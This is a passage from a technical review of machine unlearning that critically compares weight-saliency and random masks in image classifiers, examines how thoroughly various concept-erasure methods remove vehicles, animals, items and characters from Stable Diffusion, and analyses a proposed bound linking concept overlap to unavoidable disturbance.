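A second measure, the linear probe, varied less. It trains a simple classifier on the frozen features, using labelled images of every class, and checks how well it identifies the forgotten class. All the mask conditions came within 0.6 points of each other on both datasets and passed the equivalence test. But the probe is not very sensitive. On CIFAR-10, it identified 98.0% of the forgotten class's images after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining, so the test's five-point margin covers most of the gap between them. The small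 measured differences are therefore stronger evidence of equivalence than the test result.

On CIFAR-10, every condition scored close to the original model on both measures, so neither measure could show much advantage for a good mask. In this experiment, the choice of weights did not make up for a training objective that leaves the class's internal features largely intact. The experiment is less informative about objectives that do remove those features.

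Habbati and colleagues also recorded the labels that the unlearned classifiers gave to images of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the most common wrong label was the same under all three conditions. It was always the next class in alphabetical order: airplane became automobile, automobile became bird, and truck, the last class, became airplane. The code therefore probably assigned the next label on the list, although the paper describes the labels as random. This is a simpler explanation than the one Habbati and colleagues give, which is the geometry of the features. The comparison of masks is still fair, since every condition used the same labels, but the agreement is not evidence of how the network organises its classes.

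### Where the gradients lie

To explain why the masks performed alike, Habbati and colleagues measured where in the network the forget-set gradient was largest. They summed the squared gradients of the weights in each part of the network and called this sum gradient energy. Before any mask was applied, the last two of ResNet-18's four blocks and its final classification layer together held about 92% of the energy on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100.

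Gradients from the retained images had almost the same distribution, with 95% of their energy in these late layers on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. The pattern therefore comes from the trained network and doesn't depend on which class it has to forget. Habbati and colleagues argue that any mask will act on updates that already fall mostly in the late layers. Consistent with this, the early blocks' features stayed close to the original under every mask, while those of the last block changed considerably.

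However, the late layers also contain about 94% of the network's weights, judging by the paper's figures for the mask, so having 92% of the energy there is not much of a concentration. A random mask places about 94% of its free weights in those layers, and the saliency mask places 92%. The masks do act on the same part of the network, but mainly because nearly all the weights are there.

Habbati and colleagues also tested the explanation by freezing the last block and the final layer, which left only the earlier 24.8% of the weights free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. A classifier can therefore stop predicting a class without any change to its last block, which contradicts the simplest form of their explanation.

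Whether the early or late layers could change had a large effect on the features, as measured by prototype recovery. On CIFAR-100, recovery was 59.0% when only the early weights could change, compared with 25.5% for SalUn's mask. The choice of individual weights across the whole network made no clear difference to this measure.

### How much the masks overlap

If different classes use different weights, their masks should select different weights too. Habbati and colleagues compared masks with the Jaccard index, the number of weights that both masks select divided by the number that at least one selects:

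$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two random masks that each free half the weights should score one third, because they overlap on a quarter of the weights and together cover three quarters. The table gives the average scores on CIFAR-10 and the share of one mask's free weights that the other mask also frees, which is $2J/(1+J)$.

| Mask for one class compared with | Overlap $J$ | Free weights in common |
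|---|---|---|
| A random mask (expected) | 0.333 | 50% |
| The mask for another class | 0.397 | 57% |
| A mask from retained images | 0.395 | 57% |
| A mask from the same images with random labels | 0.674 | 81% |

To correct for chance, they subtract the expected overlap and divide by the largest possible excess:

$$\frac{0.397-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx0.096$$

They call this measure the specificity index, and it was 0.107 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the masks select nearly the same weights for every class and contain almost no information about the class to be forgotten.

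The index doesn't support that conclusion on its own. Masks that selected the same weights for every class would score close to 1, and a score near 0.1 means that masks for two classes have little in common beyond chance. That could be because each class has mostly its own weights, or because the ranking depends largely on noise and on the particular images. One could test this by computing two masks from separate halves of one class's images. A high overlap would point to weights that belong to the class rather than to noise or the particular images. Habbati and colleagues don't report this comparison.

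A class's mask resembled the mask from retained images as closely as it resembled the mask for another single class, so the little that the masks share is probably common to all images. When random labels replaced the correct ones, the resulting mask still had 81% of the free weights in common with the original. The images therefore strongly influence the mask even when the labels are wrong. But images of one class also share many visual features, so this test can't separate the effect of the class from that of its appearance.

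The paper also reports that SalUn's masks overlap with independent random masks exactly as much as chance predicts. The same would be true of any mask, even one that matched the concept's weights perfectly, so this result isn't evidence against saliency.

A useful mask may not have to come from the forget set. Ding and colleagues prefer masks built from retained data. In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024), they tested mask-based fine-tuning on classifiers that had to forget a random sample of CIFAR-10 images. The average gap from retraining was 0.88 for mask-based fine-tuning and 4.48 for ordinary fine-tuning.

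### Finding a concept and choosing where to edit

Nobody knows which weights in an ordinary trained network hold a concept, so researchers can't check a mask against the right answer. Comparing it with the weights picked out by another method only shows whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for language models, avoids this problem by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model is trained on it. The paper also cites Hase and colleagues, who found that the success of unlearning or model editing did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods identified.

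The weights that store a concept may not be the best ones to change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers could accurately identify the part of a language model where they had planted information, but that location didn't predict where unlearning would work better. The best choice of weights also depended on the training objective and the kind of fact. Although this experiment used language models, Habbati and colleagues' test on a classifier is consistent with the idea that the best weights to change may not be those that store the concept. The classifier stopped naming a class when training changed only early layers, which SalUn's mask would not have singled out.

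### The missing test on diffusion models

Habbati and colleagues limit their conclusion to classifiers and say that it doesn't challenge SalUn's reported results in image generation. They measured what was left in a classifier's features, whereas Fan and colleagues' random-mask test concerned the quality of generated images. A mask could protect image quality even if it made no difference to what was left in a classifier's features.

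The optimiser might also matter. Habbati and colleagues trained with SGD, which hardly changes weights with small gradients even when no mask freezes them. Adam, which Fan and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion, can change such weights much more, so the choice of mask could have more effect.

The closest test on a large generator compares different mask sizes but has no random mask. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 by training it to denoise nude images into versions edited to add clothes. They ranked the weights outside the cross-attention layers by the gradient of that loss and used the same objective and 5,000 training steps throughout. The "recovered" column gives the success rate of an attack that tries to bring nudity back without a text prompt.

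| Weights free to change | Number (millions) | Nudity recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 0.8% | 16.7 |
| Top 50% of these | 407.7 | 0.0% | 16.7 |
| Top 25% of these | 203.9 | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| Top 10% of these | 81.5 | 0.0% | 15.5 |
| All attention layers, no mask | 93.5 | 6.8% | 15.5 |

Training all the weights outside cross-attention raised FID by 2.7 points from the original model's 14.0. A 50% mask, SalUn's default size, did no better, but a 10% mask reduced FID by 1.2 points compared with training without a mask. Training only the attention layers, without a mask, gave the same FID as the 10% mask with a similar number of free weights, so the gain in quality may come from changing fewer weights. The 10% mask did resist the attack better than training only the attention layers, but only a comparison with a random 10% mask could show whether the ranking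 was responsible.

Xiang and colleagues ran the split-half check that the classifier study lacks. Masks from two halves of their nudity data had an overlap of 0.831, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance for masks of this size, so the selection is not just noise. But they didn't compute a mask for another concept, and they averaged the absolute gradients, so opposite gradients could not cancel as they can in SalUn. Weights that respond strongly to every image would then rank high in both halves, and the mask would be stable without being specific to nudity.

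No one appears to have published a scored comparison of saliency and random masks on otherwise identical diffusion models. Such a test should include a random mask that lets the same share of each layer's weights change as the saliency mask does. In Habbati and colleagues' classifiers, SalUn's mask let 92% of the first layer's weights change but only 48% of the last block's, whereas an ordinary random mask lets about half of each change. If the masks in Fan and colleagues' generator differed in a similar way, their airplane pictures may show the effect of choosing the right layers rather than the right weights within them.

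### Masks and the differences between concepts

Mask choice alone is unlikely to explain why unlearning works better for some concepts than for others. SalUn's mask for a class overlapped about as much with masks for other classes as with masks from retained data. The average overlap with other classes' masks was nearly the same for the four CIFAR-10 vehicles (0.395) and the six animals (0.399).

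The outcomes did differ by kind, but they did so under every mask. These are averages of Habbati and colleagues' per-class prototype recovery scores:

| | Vehicles | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Random mask | 96.3% | 92.2% |
| No mask | 96.9% | 91.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 40.7% | 42.1% |

Vehicles remained four to six points more recoverable than animals, whether the mask was salient, random or absent. Cats were the least recoverable class in all three conditions and account for part of the gap. The original classifiers already grouped vehicles more tightly than animals. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how compact and separate a class's features are, automobiles and ships scored 0.75 before unlearning, compared with 0.50 for cats. The gap in this experiment therefore probably reflects how the network had organised the classes before unlearning.

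## Measured differences between vehicles, animals and everyday items

Unlearning works much better on some classes than on others, but published results show no consistent ranking of vehicles, animals and everyday items. One method removed every animal it was tested on more thoroughly than any vehicle. With most other methods, the gap between categories is small, and which category is removed more thoroughly varies.

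The evidence comes from separate tables comparing methods, and the tables differ in their classes, prompts, classifiers and generators. None includes plain gradient reversal. The closest method they include is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which reverses the guidance direction instead.

### Ten Imagenette classes

Fan and colleagues removed each Imagenette class in turn from Stable Diffusion, then prompted the changed model with "an image of" and the class name. Besides SalUn and ESD they tested Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the model's attention to the words that name the target. Their 2023 unlearning accuracies were:

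| Target | Category | SalUn | ESD | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | Animal | 100% | 100% | 27.2% |
| Tench | Animal | 100% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Garbage truck | Vehicle | 100% | 100% | 41.4% |
| Cassette player | Item | 99.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Chain saw | Item | 100% | 96.8% | 48.4% |
| French horn | Item | 100% | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Gas pump | Item | 100% | 100% | 53.6% |
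| Golf ball | Item | 98.8% | 99.6% | 15.4% |
| Parachute | Item | 100% | 99.8% | 34.4% |
| Church | Building | 99.6% | 98.6% | 23.8% |

SalUn's scores are too close to the maximum to support any ranking. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per class. If so, its lowest score means that six of the 500 golf ball images were still recognisable as golf balls.

Forget-Me-Not leaves more room for differences between categories. It averages 34.8% for the two animals, 41.4% for the one vehicle (a garbage truck) and 48.4% for the six everyday items. By these averages, items are the easiest to remove and animals the hardest, but the category averages differ by at most 14 points, while scores within the items differ by as much as 78, from 15.4% to 93.8%. The items rank first only because of the cassette player; without it, they average 39.4%, slightly below the garbage truck.

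### Correcting for what the model could draw before

Those averages are not adjusted for how well the original model drew each class. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier recognised the prompted class in 15.6% of untouched Stable Diffusion v1.4's images for cassette player and 99.6% for French horn. Without any unlearning, the cassette player would therefore score 84.4% for unlearning accuracy and the French horn 0.4%.

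There are two simple ways to correct for this. Write $b$ for the share of images that the classifier recognised before unlearning and $a$ for the share afterwards:

$$\text{drop}=b-a,\qquad \text{relative removal}=1-\frac{a}{b}$$

For the cassette player under Forget-Me-Not, $a$ is 100 − 93.8 = 6.2%. The drop is 15.6 − 6.2 = 9.4 points, and the relative removal is 1 − 6.2/15.6, or 60%. For the French horn, the figure fell from 99.6% to 55.0%, a drop of 44.6 points and a relative removal of 45%. The table shows both corrections for all ten classes.

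| Target | Recognised before | After Forget-Me-Not | Drop (points) | Relative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 92.5% | 72.8% | 19.7 | 21% |
| Tench | 78.4% | 57.6% | 20.8 | 27% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 58.6% | 26.8 | 31% |
| Cassette player | 15.6% | 6.2% | 9.4 | 60% |
| Chain saw | 66.0% | 51.6% | 14.4 | 22% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 55.0% | 44.6 | 45% |
| Gas pump | 75.4% | 46.4% | 29.0 | 38% |
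| Golf ball | 97.4% | 84.6% | 12.8 | 13% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 65.6% | 32.4 | 33% |
| Church | 73.8% | 76.2% | −2.4 | −3% |

The ranking depends on the correction. By relative removal, the items come first with an average of 35%, followed by the truck at 31% and the animals at 24%. By drop, the truck comes first with 27 points, followed by the items with 24 and the animals with 20. The cassette player again causes the difference, because it ranks first by relative removal and ninth by drop. It had only 15.6 points to lose, so its drop had to be small, and its relative removal is unreliable because the denominator is so small. Without it, the items average 27 points and 30%, almost the same as the truck.

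Animals rank last on both measures, but their scores are well inside the range for items. Two animals and one truck are also too few to establish how the categories rank. The relative removal scores of the six items have a standard deviation of 17 points. If other categories vary as much, a study would need about 44 classes in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

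The original model's ability to generate a class explains the result for the cassette player better than it explains the results for the other classes. Across all ten classes, Forget-Me-Not's unlearning accuracy correlates at 0.85 with the share of images that the classifier failed to recognise before unlearning. Without the cassette player, the correlation falls to 0.42.

These corrections are rough because the "before" and "after" figures come from different papers. Churches, for example, appear more recognisable after unlearning, which should not happen, although with 500 images the 2.4-point difference could easily be chance. Differences in setup can have a larger effect. Deng and colleagues reported 90.3% for the original model on the same ten classes, while the average in the table above is 78.2%. The correction for a single class could therefore be off by ten points or more.

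For SalUn the correction makes almost no difference. Relative removal is between 98.7% and 100% for every class, because so few recognisable images remain.

### Classes that resist several methods

Golf balls and churches are hard to remove with more than one method. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* and *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* both give results by class for other methods, and these two classes are again among those that are hard to remove.

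SalUn's lowest score in 2023 was for golf balls. When the later paper reran SalUn with 300 images per class, the classifier still recognised four golf ball images (1.33%), 0.67% of the cassette players and nothing in the other eight classes. The paper's own spectral method gave the same percentages. ACE, a method that suppresses the target in both the prompted and the unprompted noise prediction, left 8.0% of golf balls recognisable and no more than 1.8% of any other class.

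In both later papers, ESD removed church less completely than any other class, with 2.6% and 2.3% of images still recognised. In Fan and colleagues' table, only chain saw was removed less completely. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, left 8.4% of churches recognisable and did worst on the garbage truck, at 14.8%. No other result in these tables suggests that the truck is unusually hard to remove, since ESD, SalUn and ACE all reduced it to 1.2% or less.

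A class that is easy to remove alone may be hard to remove with others. SalUn removed tench and gas pump completely when each was the only target, but both were among the classes it failed to remove when Deng and colleagues tried to remove all ten together.

### Four vehicles and six animals

CIFAR-10's class names allow a better comparison of vehicles with animals. *UnGuide* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) removed each of the ten names from Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated 200 images per class, and used CLIP to match each image to the closest of the ten names.

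Their own method trains a small add-on to the cross-attention layers, known as a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter learns from ESD's loss with the empty prompt replaced by a replacement prompt $c'$, such as "forest" for cat:

$$L=\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\Big(\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c')-\gamma\big[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c')\big]\Big)\Big\|^2$$

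Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the weights with the adapter, and $\gamma$, set to 2 for objects, controls how hard the model steers away from the target. At generation time UnGuide runs both versions of the model and mixes their guided predictions:

$$\hat\varepsilon = w\,\hat\varepsilon_{\text{original}}+(1-w)\,\hat\varepsilon_{\text{adapted}}$$

UnGuide first measures how much the two versions' predictions differ for the prompt. If they differ more than they do for an empty prompt, UnGuide treats the prompt as involving the target and sets $w$ to −1, which doubles the adapted prediction and subtracts the original one. Otherwise it sets $w$ to 2, so the original model dominates. The system still contains the original model, so the concept remains in that model's weights.

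The table gives the average share of target images that CLIP still recognised, with the lowest and highest class in brackets.

| | Four vehicles | Six animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.3% (96–99) | 99.5% (99–100) |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.9% (95–98) | 97.0% (92–100) |
| ESD-x | 40.6% (33–60) | 17.8% (12–29) |
| ESD-u | 20.5% (7–30) | 16.7% (12–27) |
| UCE | 17.9% (5–40) | 10.6% (2–21) |
| UnGuide | 4.7% (2–11) | 7.7% (2–16) |

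The original model drew all ten classes well, so the base-model correction would change little here.

ESD-x shows the clearest category difference in any of these tables. It did worse on all four vehicles than on any animal, with its best vehicle result at 33.1% (airplane) and its worst animal result at 28.5% (dog). If category made no difference, the four vehicles would have the four worst results only once in 210 times. This is fairly strong evidence of a real difference with this method, though it is weaker because this is the most striking of several comparisons.

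The difference does not carry over to the other methods. With ESD-u, the vehicle average was half what it was with ESD-x, while the animal average hardly changed. Airplane fell from 33.1% to 7.4% and automobile from 59.7% to 30.3%. Vehicles seem hard to remove by changing only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, but they are not hard to remove in general. UCE, which also changes only cross-attention, had the next largest gap in the same direction, but airplane, at 40.3%, accounts for much of its vehicle average.

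With UnGuide, animals were slightly harder to remove. Polowczyk and colleagues chose the training length, learning rate and replacement separately for each class, so this small gap may reflect their choices. Training length ranged from 80 steps for truck to 400 for bird.

CLIP had to assign one of the ten names to each image, even when none fitted. If unlearning replaces a car with an empty street, CLIP may still label the image "automobile", and it might label an empty forest "deer". The remaining percentages may therefore be too high, by an amount that differs between classes. This error is less likely with the ImageNet classifier used for Imagenette, which has a thousand labels.

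Polowczyk and colleagues also tested three synonyms for each target, such as "lorry", "rig" and "hauler" for truck. These widened the gap for UCE:

| Images from synonyms still recognised | Vehicles | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| ESD-x | 42.5% | 24.3% |
| ESD-u | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| UCE | 39.6% | 12.2% |
| UnGuide | 5.0% | 9.5% |

With UCE, using a synonym more than doubled the share of recognisable vehicles but barely affected animals. The original model scored almost the same for both categories, so its skill does not explain the difference. Results for single classes, however, need to be corrected for the original model's performance, because it produced a recognisable horse in only 45.7% of images for "equine", "steed" and "mount", compared with 95.1% for the airplane synonyms.

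Forget-Me-Not removed almost nothing in this test, but Fan and colleagues measured an average unlearning accuracy of 42.5% for it on Imagenette. This 40-point difference between the two experiments is larger than any difference between categories within either one.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* provides another comparison, covering two vehicles (automobile and truck) and three animals (cat, dog and horse), using a small generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce a substitute for the target, and SFRon, like SalUn, uses weight saliency.

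| | Vehicles still recognised | Animals still recognised | FID after removing a vehicle | FID after removing an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 0.0% | 7.6% | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| SFRon | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.7 | 19.1 |
| SalUn | 0.5% | 0.7% | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Spectral saliency | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.9 | 15.6 |

Here animals were harder to remove than vehicles, the opposite of the ESD-x result. Most of the difference comes from cats. The classifier still recognised 14.2% of them after Selective Amnesia and 7.4% after SFRon, and cat was also the worst class for SalUn and the spectral method. Part of this could be classifier error, since the classifier may mistake a blurred dog in a tiny image for a cat.

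FID, by contrast, was higher for all four methods when the removed class was a vehicle. Removing vehicles may do more damage, or the difference may come from the change in which classes are scored. Removing truck leaves three vehicles and six animals, while removing cat leaves four vehicles and five animals. Separating the two explanations would require the original model's FID on each set of remaining classes.

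### Damage to the other classes

Komaei Koma and colleagues measured damage more directly. After removing each Imagenette class, they generated 500 images of each of the other nine and counted how many the classifier recognised. This score needs a base-model correction too, because the original model's average depends on which class is left out. The original model scored 85.1% on the other nine classes when the target was cassette player, its worst class, and 75.8% when the target was French horn.

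The table therefore gives each unlearned model's score minus the original model's score on the same nine classes. A negative number means that unlearning made those classes less recognisable. Of the two methods not yet described, Receler adds small eraser modules to the network, and EAP uses an adversarial procedure to preserve other concepts.

| Target | UCE | ESD | Receler | ACE | EAP | Average |
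|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | +2.3 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| Tench | +1.1 | −5.1 | −2.2 | +1.4 | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| Garbage truck | +1.3 | −8.3 | −9.4 | +0.7 | −2.7 | −3.7 |
| Cassette player | +5.2 | −12.0 | −4.3 | +3.2 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Chain saw | −3.5 | −14.7 | −9.4 | −1.7 | −7.0 | −7.3 |
| French horn | +1.2 | −8.8 | −9.5 | −3.7 | −4.9 | −5.1 |
| Gas pump | +2.2 | −2.1 | −8.5 | −3.9 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
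| Golf ball | +2.9 | −8.5 | −1.1 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Parachute | +1.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Church | +1.5 | −6.3 | −2.6 | +2.5 | −4.9 | −2.0 |

The average loss is similar across categories, at 2.5 points for the animals, 2.8 for the items and 3.7 for the truck. The items include both the most harmful class to remove, chain saw, and the least harmful, parachute. The methods differ more, from an average loss of 7.5 points with ESD to an average gain of 1.6 with UCE.

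How much removing a class harms the other classes also depends on details of the training. Komaei Koma and colleagues reran Receler with one change. At each step they generated images from 20 random starting noises, used a classifier to score how clearly each image showed the target, and trained only on the top four. Removing English springer had lowered the score for the other classes by 7.9 points, but with this change it raised the score by 3.7. The effect of removing French horn went from −9.5 to +2.6, and that of removing garbage truck from −9.4 to +1.8. Chain saw and parachute were the only classes whose removal still lowered the score, by 2.7 and 0.7 points.

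Some newer methods are designed to prevent damage. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows changes to cross-attention weights only in directions that the text of the retained concepts barely uses, and adjusts this limit for each layer. The paper reports 80% less harmful content than from the unedited model. Because the method was developed for pornographic and violent images, this result doesn't show how trucks compare with dogs.

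FID by class is a much less reliable measure of damage than these recognition scores. Fan and colleagues and *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* both ran SalUn on the ten Imagenette classes, and their results disagree about which removals do the most harm:

| FID after SalUn | Fan and colleagues | Later rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Tench | 2.53 | 0.91 |
| English springer | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Garbage truck | 0.91 | 1.01 |
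| Gas pump | 1.05 | 2.78 |
| Golf ball | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| Average, two animals | 1.66 | 0.92 |
| Average, six items | 1.18 | 1.82 |

Tench had the highest FID of the ten classes in the first run and the lowest in the rerun, and animals went from the worst category to the best. Across the ten classes, the correlation between the two runs' FIDs is −0.13. For ESD, which both papers also tested, it is −0.01. A class's FID rank in one paper therefore does not predict its rank in another, even for the same method. The rerun used only 300 images per class, which makes its FIDs noisy.

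For the CIFAR-10 names, removing one class generally did little damage to the others. ESD-x, UCE and UnGuide lowered recognition of the other nine classes by about two points at most. ESD-u lowered it by an average of 9.7 points when the target was a vehicle and 13.3 when it was an animal. Removing deer caused the largest drop, from 98.5% to 73.8%, followed by removing horse, which lowered recognition to 82.2%. Deer and horse resemble each other, so overlap may be a cause, but Polowczyk and colleagues report only the average over the other nine classes, which doesn't show which of them were affected.

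### Objects compared with characters and celebrities

The difference is larger between ordinary objects and other kinds of target. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Its object group consists of apple, banana, golf ball and cat. The group includes no vehicles, and the main results average all four objects. Its character group consists of Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu. A vision-language model judged the images by answering yes-or-no questions about what they showed.

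TILDE starts from a definition of what the changed model should produce. For a prompt $c$, the new probability of an image $x$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid c)\;\propto\; p_{\text{original}}(x\mid c)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

The penalty $E(x)$ is zero until CLIP's similarity between the image and the target's name exceeds a threshold, then rises steeply. Images below the threshold keep their original probabilities relative to each other, so the method doesn't need a replacement concept.

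| | Objects: target removed | Objects: related concepts intact | Characters: target removed | Characters: related concepts intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77% | 58% | 98% | 23% |
| ESD-u | 74% | 58% | 97% | 36% |
| UCE | 62% | 87% | 92% | 57% |
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 99% | 64% |
| Average of all eleven methods | 73% | 66% | 92% | 41% |

All eleven methods removed characters more completely than objects, although for one the difference was only one point. Ten of the eleven also did more damage to related concepts when they removed characters. In George and colleagues' scores for TILDE, 72% of images of related concepts were intact when the target was an object, compared with 64% when it was a character. They nevertheless write that related concepts are harder to protect when the target is an object, because objects are more closely tied to them.

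The average removal gap of 19 points could again partly reflect how well the original model drew each group. George and colleagues report its overall accuracy as 89%, but their main results don't break this down by group. If Stable Diffusion drew Lionel Messi less reliably than a banana, Messi would have had a higher removal score before unlearning began.

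## Overlap between concepts as a cause of the differences

An image generator draws horses and donkeys in much the same way. For each prompt, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. The activations for "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field" are similar because both pictures need four legs, a mane and a field. An edit that changes how the network handles one set of activations therefore tends to change how it handles the other.

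*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) traces much of the harm to existing methods deleting everything along the target's direction in cross-attention, including visual structure that the target shares with other concepts. Some methods edit only the part of the image where the target appears, but *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't specify which meanings to preserve, so removing one fine-grained concept can still weaken similar ones. Wei and colleagues only partly removed "cassette player", which they attribute to its overlap with electronic devices in general. When they suppressed "tench", repetitive textures and watery backgrounds also faded.

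### Measuring the overlap

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, put a number on the overlap and derived from it a minimum amount of disturbance that removal must cause. Their paper, from September 2026, fixes one cross-attention layer and one denoising step. For each prompt $p$, they average the layer's output over all image positions to get a single vector, $\Phi_\theta(p)$. The vectors of all prompts whose images show concept $c$ make up its activation region, $\mathcal R_c$, and adding a margin of width $\rho$ gives $\mathcal R_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the fraction of its region that other concepts also occupy:

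$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\Big(\mathcal R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}\mathcal R_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\text{vol}\Big(\mathcal R_u^{(\rho)}\Big)}$$

A target with $\kappa=0$ has its region to itself, and one with $\kappa=1$ shares all of it. Nobody can compute volumes in a space with this many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples:

1. Choose ten plausible neighbours for the target and three unrelated concepts, such as jellyfish, as controls.
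2. Run the same 50 prompts for every concept, changing only the concept's name, and record the activations in the middle of the U-Net at step 25 of 50.
3. Keep the candidates whose average activation lies close to the target's.
4. Set the margin to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
5. Count the share of the target's activations that have a neighbour's activation within that margin.

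In Stable Diffusion v1.4, neighbouring concepts together cover 89% of the samples for dog, 82% for bear, 81% for horse, 77% for cat and 27% for castle. The number of neighbours matters little. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse samples, ponies bring the total to 81%, and five more neighbours add nothing. Castle has six neighbours, including fortress and palace, but each covers only 5% to 12% of its samples.

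Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound, because leaving out concepts can only reduce the overlap. But they count samples instead of measuring volume, and a wider margin would raise the estimate. It also depends on the denoising step and layer at which they measure. At step 10, castle scores 0.77, not far below dog's 0.95. The ranking varies less than the values, although castle (0.39) scored above cat (0.36) in one of the six layers they tried.

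### The minimum disturbance

The bound relates three quantities. Removal is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt at all produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The disturbance $\gamma$ is the average distance that unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The constant $L$ limits how fast the probability of seeing a concept can change as the activation moves. The result is

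$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

It rests on two stated assumptions. One is smoothness. If $g_c(\theta,p)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ draws concept $c$ for prompt $p$, then for the original model and the edited one, and for any two prompts,

$$|g_c(\theta',p)-g_c(\theta'',p')|\;\le\;L\,\|\Phi_{\theta'}(p)-\Phi_{\theta''}(p')\|$$

The other is that robust removal moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$. The proof then takes three steps:

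1. Before unlearning, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse with probability 1, and afterwards with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By smoothness, its activation must have moved at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, so $\Delta$ is at least that large.
2. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region. Their prompts that fall in the shared part move by at least $\Delta$ too, so the average movement over all their prompts is at least $\kappa\Delta$.
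3. Substituting the value of $\Delta$ from step 1 gives the bound.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the minimum is $0.89\times0.95/L \approx 0.85/L$ for dog and $0.27\times0.95/L \approx 0.26/L$ for castle. The minimum disturbance to other concepts is therefore more than three times as large for dog. With the values of κ from denoising step 10, the minimums would be much closer, at $0.90/L$ and $0.73/L$.

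By the same formula, if an edit keeps the disturbance to at most $0.2/L$, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $1-0.2/\kappa$, which is 0.78 for dog and 0.26 for castle. After such an edit, some prompt would still produce a dog at least 78% of the time.

### Gaps in the proof

The second step also assumes that at least a fraction κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the shared part of the target's region. The paper states this assumption only in its appendix. But κ measures how much of the target's region the other concepts cover, which can differ greatly from the share of their prompts that fall there. Of the 64 concepts besides dog in the study's vocabulary, five count as dog's neighbours. Even if every prompt about those five fell inside the dog region, they would make up 8% of the prompts about other concepts, far short of the required 89%.

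If $q$ is the share of other concepts' prompts that actually land in the overlap, the argument supports $\gamma\ge q(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Perfect removal without any disturbance is still impossible when $q$ is above zero, but the lower bound on $\gamma$ need not grow in proportion to $\kappa$. Averaging only over neighbours would raise $q$ but wouldn't make it equal to $\kappa$.

The same step assumes that an edit affects two prompts similarly if their activations are close. But the effect can also depend on the words themselves, so an edit could in principle affect "horse" without affecting "donkey".

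Wang and colleagues checked smoothness by comparing hundreds of prompt pairs in the original model, and no pair implied an $L$ above 0.174. But the proof compares the original model with the edited one, which this experiment doesn't cover. An edit that acts only after the measured layer and denoising step could remove the target without moving the measured activation, and then no finite $L$ would satisfy the assumption. The evidence for minimum displacement is more direct. Six methods that removed horses moved the horse activations by about 6 to 16 units on average, in line with the minimum of 5.5 that $L=0.174$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ imply.

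Finally, the bound applies only to activations. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves, but the picture need not change at all. For example, a donkey's activation could move a long way and still produce a donkey. Experiments are needed to test whether overlap predicts visible damage.

### Thirteen methods and ten targets

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on their five targets and four of those methods on five more targets, all in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used CLIP to assign each image to one concept in a fixed list. They measured damage with a score called neighbour preservation. For each neighbour, they divided the share of images that CLIP classified correctly after unlearning by the share before, then averaged the results over the neighbours. A score of 100% means no loss.

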